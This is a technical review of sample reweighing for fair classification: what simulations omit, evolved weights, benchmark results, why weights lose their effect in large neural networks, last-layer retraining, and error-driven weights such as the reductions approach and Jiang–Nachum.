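
### What the simulations leave out

All the simulated labels are correct, so the difference in base rates is real and every extra missed case is a person with the illness. Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to explain how wrong labels could change whether reweighing helps or harms patients. If a minority group really has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighing lowers the group's predicted risk and more patients are missed. But if its members are less likely to be screened, the records may show a base rate below the true one. Reweighing would then raise the group's predicted risk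 and might correct part of the error. A hospital would need evidence about its screening to know which situation it was in.

The simulated features were also independent of group membership, which leaves out a common situation in medicine, where developers remove race from the inputs but correlated features still carry some of the same information. Ionescu and colleagues used a single threshold of 0.5. A hospital screening for a rare illness might choose a much lower one, and the number of extra missed cases would then depend on how many patients have scores near that threshold. The researchers did not compare reweighing with any alternative, though they suggest separate thresholds for each group when the aim is to equalise FNRs.

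### Searching for better weights

Reweighing calculates one weight for each combination of group and label, without looking at any predictions. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* tested whether a search could find better values for the same small set of weights. It used a genetic algorithm, a method of trial and error loosely modelled on natural selection:

1. Create 20 random sets of weights, with each weight between 0 and 2.
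2. Train a random forest with each set, and use cross-validation on the training data to score its predictive performance and its fairness.
3. Combine the weights of successful sets to make 20 new ones, and change a few values at random.
4. Score the new sets, keep the best 20 of the 40, and repeat.

The search tried 1,000 sets of weights over 50 generations. For comparison, the researchers trained 1,000 random forests with equal weights and 1,000 with reweighing, changing only the random seed. They did this on 20 splits of each of 11 datasets, including two from a Los Angeles hospital that screened patients for depression around childbirth.

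To compare the methods, the researchers kept only the models that no other model from the same run beat on both performance and fairness. They measured the hypervolume, which is the area of the space of possible scores that these models covered. A larger hypervolume means a better range of trade-offs.

One fairness measure was the demographic parity gap. The other took the difference between each group's FNR and the overall FNR, multiplied it by a factor for how common positives were in the group, and used the largest result. The measure of predictive performance was either accuracy or the area under the ROC curve. The table shows the number of datasets, out of 11, on which the evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives.

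| Performance measure | With demographic parity | With the FNR measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 2 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 7 | 5 |

Across all the datasets, reweighing did not differ significantly from equal weights on either fairness measure. This does not contradict the simulations, because hypervolume measures the area covered by the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Reweighing could lower both a model's gap and its accuracy, which would change the trade-off without adding much area.

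The paper suggests that demographic parity was easier to improve because a model can achieve it by giving fewer people a positive prediction. In its example of six people, group A has one positive and one negative, and the model rejects both. Group B has two positives and two negatives, and the model accepts both positives and one negative. After reweighting, the model accepts only one of group B's positives. Accuracy stays at four out of six, and the demographic parity gap falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The paper states that both groups ended up with worse outcomes, but group A's outcomes did not change. The gap narrowed only because group B lost two positive predictions, one of them correct.

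The example shows how a harmful change can improve a fairness measure, but it does not explain the difference between the two measures, because the same change also halves the FNR measure and cuts the equal opportunity gap from 1 to 0.5. A likelier explanation is that the FNR measure had less room to improve. It multiplies two fractions, so it is often close to zero before anyone adjusts the weights.

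The comparison also favours the search. Equal weights and reweighing each provide only one set of weights, so their 1,000 models differ only by chance. The genetic algorithm can try extreme weights that make a model give nearly everyone the same answer, which brings either fairness measure close to zero and extends the range of trade-offs. The researchers also used test scores to select the models that count towards the area, and a developer would have to choose among them without those scores. The study is therefore good evidence that the formula of Kamiran and Calders misses useful weights, but weaker evidence of how much a developer would gain by searching for them.

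### The first experiments on real data

In 2011, Kamiran and Calders tested their own methods on a Dutch census, a dataset of crime in American communities and Adult. They used ten-fold cross-validation with a decision tree, naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) and three versions of nearest neighbours, which classifies people by the labels of similar people. They measured only the demographic parity gap, not equal opportunity.

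Reweighing kept accuracy high, but it generally offered a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than changing some of the labels. It also did worse than preferential sampling, which duplicates some records and drops others. On the Adult dataset, preferential sampling reduced a decision tree's demographic parity gap from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

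Preferential sampling takes its target cell sizes from the same formula as reweighing, but it reaches them by duplicating or dropping the people nearest to the decision boundary, while reweighing changes the weight of everyone in a cell by the same factor. Two training sets can therefore have the same balance of groups and labels and still produce classifiers with different gaps, because a constraint on cell totals does not control which members of a cell gain or lose weight.

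### The same weights in different learners

*Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues, 2023) examines how much the learner matters on real data by applying reweighing to five learners on Adult and COMPAS. It uses AIF360, IBM's open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. The table gives the disadvantaged group's true positive rate minus the other group's, before and after reweighing.

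| Learner | Adult, race | Adult, sex | COMPAS, race | COMPAS, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −0.29 → 0.03 | −0.32 → 0.02 | −0.20 → −0.13 | −0.31 → −0.09 |
| Logistic regression | – | −0.38 → 0.03 | −0.19 → 0.12 | −0.14 → 0.01 |
| Random forest | −0.11 → 0.03 | −0.38 → −0.08 | −0.12 → 0.20 | −0.30 → −0.08 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.14 → −0.14 | −0.53 → −0.53 | −0.11 → −0.24 | −0.14 → −0.17 |

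Reweighing nearly closed several large gaps, especially on Adult, but on COMPAS with race the result depended on the learner. Naive Bayes shrank the gap but kept its direction, logistic regression reversed it, and the random forest reversed it and made it larger than the original. All three used the same data and weights, so the differences come from the learners. The protected attribute mattered too, since reweighing COMPAS by sex left logistic regression with almost no gap.

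For logistic regression on COMPAS with race, the gap changed sign, meaning the disadvantage moved from one group to the other. The absolute gap fell from 0.19 to 0.12, which looks like a moderate improvement if reported without the signs.

Some of the published figures are unreliable. For race on the Adult dataset, the results for logistic regression and nearest neighbours are almost identical, probably because of a copying error, so the table omits the logistic regression figure. Standard nearest-neighbour classifiers do not use training weights, which would explain why their gaps on Adult did not change. Their gaps on COMPAS did change, so something else in the procedure may have differed between the runs.

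The results for decision trees are even less credible. Hastings Blow and colleagues report that reweighing eliminated the trees' gap in true positive rates and raised their balanced accuracy to 1.0 on both datasets. No realistic classifier predicts income or reoffending perfectly. On Adult, the reweighed tree's rate of positive predictions differed by 0.191 between the sexes, close to the 0.1945 difference in the labels. The evaluation probably compared the true labels with themselves. The paper's conclusion that reweighing works best for decision trees is therefore unreliable, although Ionescu and colleagues cite it in their review of earlier work. In their own simulations, a decision tree was the learner for which reweighing created a gap.

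Other experiments also suggest that the effect of reweighing depends on the learner. On COMPAS, reweighing roughly halved the gap for logistic regression in the FairBalance experiments but barely changed it for boosted stumps in the FairProj tests. The two studies also defined the groups differently, so the learner may not explain all of the difference.

### Larger benchmarks

Two datasets are too few to establish how often such interventions succeed. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison, covering 17 methods, including reweighing, on eight tasks built from five datasets. Each task pairs a dataset with one protected attribute, so Adult with sex and Adult with race are separate tasks. The study used four measures of fairness and 11 of predictive performance.

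The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of the cases and significantly reduced predictive performance in 53%. In 25%, both got worse. These figures combine all 17 methods, so they are not the success rate of reweighing alone. The share of cases with a significant improvement in fairness ranged from 24% to 59%, depending on the fairness measure. Results also varied with the task, the model and the protected attribute. The most successful method beat the others in only 30% of the cases.

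More recent benchmarks are more favourable to reweighing, at least compared with other ways of changing the training data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested three such methods on four datasets of synthetic records, generated to resemble real ones while limiting what they could reveal about any individual. Reweighing gave the most stable and predictable improvements in fairness, but Learning Fair Representations, which rewrites people's features to hide their group, often brought the gaps closer to zero. All three methods generally reduced predictive performance somewhat, and how they compared changed little when the researchers weakened the privacy protection.

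*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) compared four methods on three datasets and found that reweighing made all three datasets fairer. But this finding is about the groups' shares of positive labels in the weighted data, which reweighing makes equal by design, not about a classifier's predictions.

### Why the gap needs the groups' error rates beside it

A gap can also close because the classifier has almost stopped giving anyone a positive prediction. *Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) tested seven methods of reducing bias, not including reweighing, on five datasets. For example, on the Adult dataset, Learning Fair Representations reduced a neural network's equal opportunity gap from 0.139 to 0.0 in this way, while accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 76.6%.

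The treated network predicted a high income for 0.5% of people, although 23.9% had one, so it could have identified at most about 2% of the high earners. The equal opportunity gap was zero because the network missed nearly every high earner of either sex. Its scores were also almost useless for ranking people of the same sex. The chance that a randomly chosen high earner scored above a randomly chosen low earner was about 50% among women and 51% among men.

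Another method in the same experiment gave a positive prediction to 39.3% of people. Goethals and colleagues argue that comparing the accuracy of models that accept different numbers of people is misleading, because an organisation usually has a limited number of places or loans to give. They recommend evaluating the scores separately from the threshold, so that a change in how many people a model accepts is not mistaken for a change in how well it ranks them.

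Reporting each group's FNR before and after the intervention would expose all of these failures. It would show a rise from 30.7% to 36.8% for the small group with the higher base rate in the simulations, a disadvantage that moved to the other group on COMPAS, and an FNR near 100% for both sexes on Adult. The report should also include the number of positives in each group, so that readers can convert a change in the rate into a number of people. Readers also need the false positive rate to judge whether the change was worthwhile, since the small group in the simulations had 82 more missed cases but 72 fewer false alarms.

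Even complete group rates do not show whose predictions changed. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, found that methods with similar fairness and accuracy can differ in how many people they affect and which ones. For example, a group's FNR could stay at 30% while the model misses a different set of patients. A developer can detect this by comparing the two models' predictions for each person in the same test data, and counting how many positives in each group gained a correct prediction and how many lost one.

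## Do the weights still matter in large neural networks?

Most of the classifiers in these tests could not fit their training data perfectly, so avoiding some mistakes meant making others, and the weights affected which ones they made. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, which removes this trade-off. If training then continues for long enough, the weights lose most of their influence. They still matter if training stops early, if a penalty keeps the network's parameters small, or if the developer retrains only the last layer.

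### A fixed shift in a growing margin

With labels coded as 1 and −1, the margin of an example is m = y f(x), its label times its score. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows as the score moves further from zero. Neural networks usually train on the logistic loss or its version for several classes. For large margins, the logistic loss is almost exactly exp(−m), the loss that boosting uses. Multiplying the weight of an example by c gives

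c exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln c))

An example with weight c then has the same loss as an unweighted one whose margin is smaller by ln c. A weight of 256 is equivalent to reducing the margin by only 5.5. In the 1,000-person example, the exact KL projection multiplies or divides weights by √3, which is equivalent to changing margins by 0.55.

For the ideal classifier, a shift of this size in the log-odds permanently moves the threshold, because the true log-odds are finite. A network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up all its scores, so its margins keep growing while the shift stays the same size.

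A case with two examples shows how slowly the effect of the weights fades during training. Put a positive at x = 1 and a negative at x = −1, and let the score be f(x) = ax + b. With equal weights, the classifier accepts everything above x = 0. If the positive has 256 times the weight of the negative, the best b for a given slope a is ½ ln 256, or 2.77, which puts the cutoff at −2.77/a. Starting from zero, with weights that sum to 1 and a learning rate of 1, gradient descent puts the cutoff at about −0.56 after 1,000 steps. After a million steps, the cutoff is at −0.24 and still moving toward zero.

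A developer can therefore satisfy the fairness constraint exactly and end up with nearly the same classifier as without it. Suppose the developer projects the weights and trains a large network until it makes no training mistakes. The network accepts every positive in the training data, so both groups have a true positive rate of 1 there and the gap is zero. The weighted error e is also zero, and so is the bound e/m on the gap. But the same would be true with equal weights, and none of this limits the gap among new people.

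### Evidence from images and sentences

Byrd and Lipton (2019) provided the first experimental evidence in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 small photos of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), that share had no clear relation to the weights.

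The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. These figures are not quite comparable, because each weighted model's label was a majority vote over nine runs, which cancels much of the random variation. The weights may therefore still have had some effect.

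Byrd and Lipton found that the weights' effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new task.) With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so they would normally stop while the weights still had an effect. The same reasoning suggests that a much larger language model would respond to weights during a short fine-tuning run, but the experiment did not include one.

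Other training choices determined how much of the effect survived:

- An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of it.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.
- In a residual network, an effect remained after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but vanished without it.

The L2 penalty result is a problem for anyone relying on balanced weights, because the same weights can produce different classifiers at different penalty strengths, and developers usually choose the penalty strength for unrelated reasons.

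Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the training labels, but the network could still fit every label, and the weights still made little difference. All these weights were set by class rather than by group and label, but the argument about margins applies to any fixed weights.

### The theory and its limits

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading mathematically. For a linear model that can separate the training data, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That boundary depends on where the examples are and not on their weights. After t steps, the distance between the model's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

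(log n + KL(p\*‖w) + M) / (γ\* log t)

Here n is the number of examples, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and γ\* is the largest possible margin. The weights w appear only in the numerator, so they can change how quickly the model converges but not what it converges to. The distribution p\* is concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary, so weights close to p\* speed up training the most. There is no reason to expect such weights to balance the groups.

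For neural networks, the theorem is weaker. It assumes that the loss has an exponential tail, that multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the scores by a power of that constant (which rules out bias terms in common designs), and that the network separates the data at some point. Under these assumptions, as the penalty on the parameters shrinks to zero, the network's margin, adjusted for the size of its parameters, approaches the largest possible value whatever the weights are. Two networks could reach the same margin and still classify some new people differently, so the theorem does not prove that the weights have no effect on decisions. The accompanying experiments used artificial data and a network with only five hidden units.

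The theory also explains why weights mattered so much in the earlier experiments on tabular data. Xu and colleagues show that when a linear model cannot separate some of the examples, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on them. In datasets such as Adult, people with the same recorded features often have different outcomes, so a simple model cannot fit them all. Stopping training early and using a strong penalty also preserve the effect, because both keep the parameters from growing without limit.

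### Changing the margins instead

If weights lose their effect because they only add a constant to a growing margin, one remedy is to multiply the margin instead. In the two-example case, suppose the loss on the positive is exp(−m/2) and the loss on the negative is still exp(−m). The positive then needs twice the negative's margin to reach the same loss. As the slope grows, the cutoff settles at −1/3 instead of returning to zero.

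Kini and colleagues showed in 2021 that corrections for imbalance still work in networks that fit their data if the corrections act on the scores inside the loss, according to *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026). Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, call one such method the vector scaling loss.

Under the exponential loss, subtracting a constant from the margin is the same as multiplying the weight, so its effect also fades with training. Multiplying the margin instead has a lasting effect, but the developer still has to choose a multiplier for each cell. Multipliers based only on cell counts could widen the gap, as weights can, and in a network that fits its data the harm would not fade with further training.

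### Why removing examples can work better

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested balanced weights on the celebrity photos that Schrouff and colleagues later used. The task was again to detect blond hair. Each of the four cells had the same total weight, and the researchers measured worst-group error, the highest error rate in any cell.

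The smallest network misclassified some of its training photos, and its worst-group error on new photos was 25.6%. The largest networks classified every training photo correctly, but their worst-group error on new photos was over 60%. The worst group was blond men. If blond is the positive label, the largest networks had a true positive rate for men of 1 on the training photos and below 0.4 on new ones.

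On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds, large models trained with weights had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, compared with about 44% without weights, so the weights made almost no difference.

Discarding photos until the four cells were the same size worked much better for the worst group. This left only 3.4% of the celebrity photos, yet a large network trained on the remaining photos had a worst-group error of 15.1%. But its average error was 11.1%, more than twice the 4.6% of the best large network trained on all the photos with equal weights.

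Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by how many examples a network has to memorise. Their proof covers a simplified linear model, but an example illustrates the idea. Suppose that 2,700 of 3,000 photos follow a misleading pattern, such as water birds appearing on water, and 300 break it. A network that relies on the background has to memorise the 300 exceptions. Suppose also that the bird is harder to make out, so a network that relies on it has to memorise 20% of all the photos, or 600. Training favours solutions that need less memorising, so the network uses the background. Giving the exceptions nine times the weight doesn't change this, because there are still only 300 of them to memorise. If the developer instead discards 2,400 of the typical photos, 300 of each kind remain. Relying on the background still means memorising 300 photos, but relying on the bird now means memorising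 only 120, so training favours the bird.

### Stopping while the weights still work

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that weighting did almost as well as discarding data when they stopped training at the right time. They compared methods on the two sets of photos and on two text datasets, MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and CivilComments, where the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and kept the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. They applied the weights by drawing examples from small cells more often, which on average has the same effect as weighting the losses.

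| Training | Celebrity photos | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average if chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Cells weighted equally | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Cells cut to equal size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |

The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent. The last column shows the results when the developer chooses the settings and the epoch by average accuracy, which requires no group labels for the validation data. Weighting then loses 17 points and is only slightly better than ordinary training, while discarding data loses 10 points. Using group results to choose when to stop improved even ordinary training by more than weighting did, so much of the benefit a developer might credit to balanced weights could come from the choice of stopping point.

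In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image models and BERT without early stopping, until the training loss was very small. They balanced the classes but not the groups. On the celebrity photos and CivilComments, when they weighted the rarer class more heavily, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, until it was no better than without balancing. They suspect that the models overfitted to the smallest cell, whose few examples had very large weights.

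Discarding examples from the larger class until it matched the smaller one helped on the celebrity photos but hurt performance on Waterbirds. The larger class in Waterbirds, land birds, includes a small group pictured on water, and cutting the class by a factor of 3.3 left very few of them. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding only part of the larger class and sampling the smaller one more often.

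In January 2026, Zhao and Thrampoulidis offered an explanation of why weights help early in training. Their simplified model replaces the network's internal features with freely adjustable numbers and uses squared loss. Half the classes are common and half are rare, with R times as many examples in each common class as in each rare one. The model learns to distinguish the common classes from each other at time 1/√R and the rare classes from each other at time 1. These are the earliest and latest distinctions it learns, and the delay between them, divided by the earlier time, is √R − 1.

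With weights proportional to one over the square root of class size, the relative delay is

√2 · √(R + 1)/(√R + 1) − 1

With weighting, the delay is never more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, however large the imbalance. For R = 10, weighting cuts the delay from 2.16 to 0.13. The weighted and unweighted versions both end up fitting the labels exactly, so only the order of learning differs.

A small test on handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each of two digits and 10 for each of two others, followed the same pattern. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The result also depended on which digits were rare, because some pairs are harder to tell apart. In both the model and the test, the rare categories are classes that the network is trained to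 recognise, so this analysis does not cover small demographic groups within a class.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network is usually a linear classifier that acts on features computed by the earlier layers. A developer can freeze those layers and retrain only the last one on data held out from the original training. The last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network and often cannot fit all the held-out examples, so training weights can have a lasting effect on the classifier it learns.

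In June 2025, Stromberg and colleagues calculated which weight makes the error rates of two classes equal. Let π₊ be the share of examples in the rarer class, π₋ the share in the other, and δ the number of feature dimensions divided by the number of retraining examples. The usual choice is to multiply the weight of the rarer class by π₋/π₊, which gives both classes the same total. The correct factor in their model is larger:

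π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ)

If 20% of the examples are in the rarer class and there are five examples per dimension, δ is 0.2 and the factor is 7, compared with the usual 4. The two factors agree only when the classes are the same size or the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions. If δ is at least 2π₊ (0.4 here), the rarer class has a higher error rate whatever the weight. Equal total weights therefore leave the errors unequal even in a model where weights affect the predictions.

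The formula assumes squared loss, very large numbers of examples and dimensions, and normally distributed features with the same spread in every direction. Under these assumptions, weighting is better than discarding data. In the example, if each class average is two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the best weight gives an error of about 5.5% in both classes, while cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller one gives about 9.1%.

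Stromberg and colleagues also tested the formula on real photos, including a task of detecting straight hair, which 21% of the photos showed. For this task, they counted only the three dimensions that contained nearly all the variation. With 20 retraining photos, the formula's weight gave a much lower error in the worse class than the usual weight. With 1,000 photos, the two weights were nearly equal, but neither gave the best result, perhaps because the validation and test photos differed slightly. These experiments compared errors between classes, so they do not show whether the same weights would reduce a gap between men and women.

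Retraining the last layer can also help the worst cell. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found little support for their initial hypothesis that retraining benefits from gradient descent's tendency towards the maximum-margin classifier. The last layer approached that classifier extremely slowly, and the size of its margin was not closely related to accuracy in the different cells. The theoretical limit in which the weights stop having an effect may therefore be a poor guide to the end of a normal training run.

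The balance of the held-out data explained the results much better. Retraining did not improve on ordinary training when the held-out cells had the same proportions as the original training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the cells were closer to equal in size. Hill and colleagues conclude that two methods that had seemed to work without group labels succeed mostly because they balance the cells indirectly. Balancing the cells directly still gives the best results and requires group labels only for the held-out examples.

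## What changes if the weights follow the classifier's measured errors?

The classifier's predictions, unlike counts of positives, show which group's positives it misses more often. A developer can train with equal weights, measure each group's true positive rate, raise the weight on positives from the group with the lower rate, and retrain, repeating these adjustments until the gap is small enough.

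In the second constructed population, where the count-based constraint widened the gap from 0.075 to 0.45, this loop moves weight in the opposite direction. Group 1 has the lower true positive rate, so its positives gain weight even though they already outnumber group 0's by three to one.

The loop can still overshoot. If the developer changes only the weight of group 1's positives, the ideal group-aware classifier makes the same decisions until that weight passes 1.5. It then also accepts the members of group 1 whose probability of being positive is 0.4. The group's true positive rate jumps from 0.75 to 0.917, and the gap becomes 0.092 in group 1's favor. Because of this jump, changing that weight alone cannot close the gap. The developer can avoid this by also lowering the weight of group 0's positives, or by choosing at random between two classifiers.

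### Deriving weights from a constraint on predictions

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, start from a constraint on the predictions and work out which weights it implies. For equal opportunity, the aim is the lowest error rate for which TPR₁ − TPR₀ lies between −ε and ε. (Their version compares each group's rate with the overall rate, but for two groups it leads to the same family of weights.)

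Give the upper and lower limits the multipliers λ⁺ and λ⁻, neither of them negative, and write λ for λ⁺ − λ⁻. For fixed multipliers, the best classifier minimises

err(h) + λ(TPR₁ − TPR₀)

Both parts are sums over people. Suppose there are n people, of whom a share p₁ are positives of group 1. Accepting one of these positives raises TPR₁ by 1/(np₁), which adds λ/(np₁) to the objective. Rejecting the same person is a mistake and adds 1/n. After multiplying by n, accepting costs λ/p₁ and rejecting costs 1. Only the difference between the two costs affects training, so the weights are

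1 − λ/p₁ for each positive in group 1, and 1 + λ/p₀ for each positive in group 0

Negatives keep a weight of 1. These weights are the factors found earlier for the ideal classifier, with λ in place of t. The new derivation assumes nothing about the classifier, so they also work for group-blind rules and simple trees. In the second population, λ = −0.03 gives weights of 1.125 and 0.625 and closes the gap.

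Agarwal and colleagues note that their reductions method can produce Kamiran–Calders weights when it is used for equalized odds, where it adjusts the negatives too. In the 1,000-person example, those weights multiply the positives by 0.8 and 1.6, which corresponds to λ = 0.048. A fixed rule keeps λ at that value, while the reductions approach searches for the value that the measured gap requires.

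If λ is greater than p₁, the weight on group 1's positives becomes negative, because accepting them now carries a larger penalty than rejecting them. The method then treats these people as negatives with a positive weight. This raises the legal concern about altered labels that Jiang and Nachum describe.

### Searching for the multiplier

The main algorithm, exponentiated gradient, keeps a running score for each limit, θ⁺ and θ⁻, both starting at zero:

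1. Set λ⁺ = B exp(θ⁺)/(1 + exp(θ⁺) + exp(θ⁻)), and λ⁻ likewise. The constant B caps their sum.
2. Train a classifier with the resulting weights.
3. Measure its gap, TPR₁ − TPR₀. Add a step size times (gap − ε) to θ⁺, and the same step size times (−gap − ε) to θ⁻.
4. Repeat until the average of the classifiers is close enough to the best solution.

In the first round the two multipliers are equal, so λ is zero and the classifier is unweighted. If group 1 then has the lower true positive rate, θ⁻ becomes larger than θ⁺, λ becomes negative, and group 1's positives gain weight.

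The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. This solves the overshooting problem. Group 1's true positive rate averages 0.825, the same as group 0's, if the original classifier makes 55% of decisions and the one with a rate of 0.917 makes the other 45%. The drawback is that two applicants with identical records can get different answers.

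*FIFA* (2022), which combines the reductions approach with a different training loss, describes grid search as the deterministic version of that approach. The developer trains one classifier for each of a range of multipliers and keeps the one with the preferred trade-off. For two groups, equal opportunity requires a search over one number and equalized odds over two. For four groups, equalized odds would require a search over six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. *BiMi Sheets* warns that grid search in IBM's toolkit can leave two groups differing by up to twice the limit the developer sets. This can happen when a method compares each group with the overall rate, because one group can be above it and the other below.

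### What the reductions guarantee promises

Let Q be the randomised classifier that the algorithm returns and Q\* the most accurate one that meets the constraint on the whole population. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

err(Q) ≤ err(Q\*) + 2ν + (sampling error)

and that Q exceeds each fairness limit by at most

(1 + 2ν)/B + (sampling error)

Here ν measures how far the search is from its solution when it stops. For most kinds of classifier, the sampling error in the top line shrinks like 1/√n. In the fairness limit, the number of examples in each relevant cell takes the place of n, so the guarantee is weak for a group with few positives, even in a large dataset.

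The term with B can also be large. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, it allows an extra violation of 0.10. Raising B to 100 cuts this to 0.01, but the worst-case number of rounds for equal opportunity with two groups then becomes 2.6 billion. The algorithm calculates ν as it runs, so it can stop once ν reaches 0.01, which may take far fewer rounds.

The theorem also requires a learner that finds the lowest weighted error among all the classifiers it can express. Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and boosted trees, which minimise smooth losses instead. An implementation can therefore fail to achieve what the theorem guarantees. This may have happened in the FairProj tests, where the exponentiated-gradient baseline apparently made the same prediction for everyone.

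The reductions approach matched or beat the alternatives on new data, within statistical uncertainty, in its developers' own tests of demographic parity and equalized odds. They used Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census and American law student records. Kamiran–Calders weights, which they tested only for demographic parity, gave good accuracy for the fairness achieved but often left a substantial demographic parity gap, as one would expect from a method that offers only one trade-off between accuracy and fairness and never checks the predictions.

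### Weights that undo biased labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019) also update the weights from measured errors, but they aim to recover the true labels. They assume that each person has a true probability of being positive, and that these probabilities satisfy the chosen fairness criterion. They also assume that a biased process produces the recorded labels, using probabilities that are as close to the true ones in KL divergence as a given amount of unfairness allows. They have in mind assessors who try to be accurate but are prejudiced, perhaps unconsciously.

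The KL divergence again leads to an exponential solution:

recorded P(y | x) ∝ true P(y | x) · exp(−Σ λₖ cₖ(x, y))

where cₖ is the function that defines fairness criterion k. For demographic parity, the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by one constant in each group. Weights proportional to exp(Σ λₖ cₖ(x, y)), scaled so that the weights for the two possible labels of the same person sum to 1, reverse the effect. Jiang and Nachum's theorem states that training on the recorded labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a different mix of people.

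Suppose bias divides the odds in group 0 by three. Strong candidates with a true probability of 0.75 then have a recorded probability of 0.50, and weak candidates with a true probability of 0.25 have a recorded probability of 0.10. The correct weights are 0.75 for positives and 0.25 for negatives. Among strong candidates, the weighted share of positives is

0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50) = 0.75

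and the same calculation for weak candidates gives 0.25, so both true probabilities return. The mix of people changes because a strong candidate now has an average weight of 0.50 and a weak one 0.30. This makes no difference to a classifier flexible enough to learn each probability separately, but it can affect a simpler one.

For demographic parity, the assumption requires the groups' true base rates to be equal. It also excludes the random mislabelling discussed earlier, although positives that are missing at random fit the formula.

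The theorem applies only approximately to equal opportunity. In this case, the function cₖ depends on the unknown true labels, so Jiang and Nachum replace it with a constant for each group and label, and measure true positive rates on the recorded labels.

They also prove that the trained classifier approaches the true probabilities as the data grow, if the multipliers are correct. The theorem does not show that the update loop finds the correct multipliers. The bound on the error shrinks like n^(−1/(4 + 2D)), where n is the number of training examples and D is the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data. The rate is better if the features vary in only a few dimensions.

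### The update loop and its results

The loop starts with every λₖ at zero. After each round of training, it takes group k's true positive rate minus the overall rate, multiplies this by a step size, and subtracts the result from λₖ. In the simplest case, where each person belongs to one group, positives in group k then get a weight of exp(λₖ)/(1 + exp(λₖ)) and negatives get 1/(1 + exp(λₖ)).

On the second constructed population, with a step size of 1, the loop lowers group 0's multiplier by 0.056 and raises group 1's by 0.019 in each update. After eight updates, group 0's threshold passes 0.6, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.75, and the weights stop changing.

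Jiang and Nachum tested the method with logistic regression on five datasets, running the loop 100 times. The table compares it with ordinary training, separate thresholds for each group, and a training objective that includes a smooth approximation of the constraint. Each entry gives the equal opportunity violation, measured against the overall true positive rate, followed by the error rate on test data.

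| Dataset | Ordinary | Group thresholds | Smooth constraint | Error-driven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 0.145 / 9.4% | 0.051 / 9.6% | 0.124 / 9.9% | 0.043 / 9.5% |
| COMPAS | 0.237 / 31.5% | 0.026 / 31.6% | 0.114 / 36.9% | 0.077 / 33.6% |
| Communities and Crime | 0.551 / 11.6% | 0.058 / 17.6% | 0.090 / 28.5% | 0.083 / 26.9% |
| German Credit | 0.112 / 24.9% | 0.092 / 24.5% | 0.076 / 27.3% | 0.066 / 25.5% |
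| Adult | 0.120 / 14.2% | 0.017 / 14.4% | 0.037 / 19.7% | 0.009 / 14.5% |

The loop reduced the violation on every dataset and gave the smallest violation on three of the five. On the other two, group thresholds were both fairer and more accurate. The loop's error rate of 26.9% on Communities and Crime is poor, because only about 30% of the communities count as high-crime, so predicting low crime everywhere would have an error rate of about 30%.

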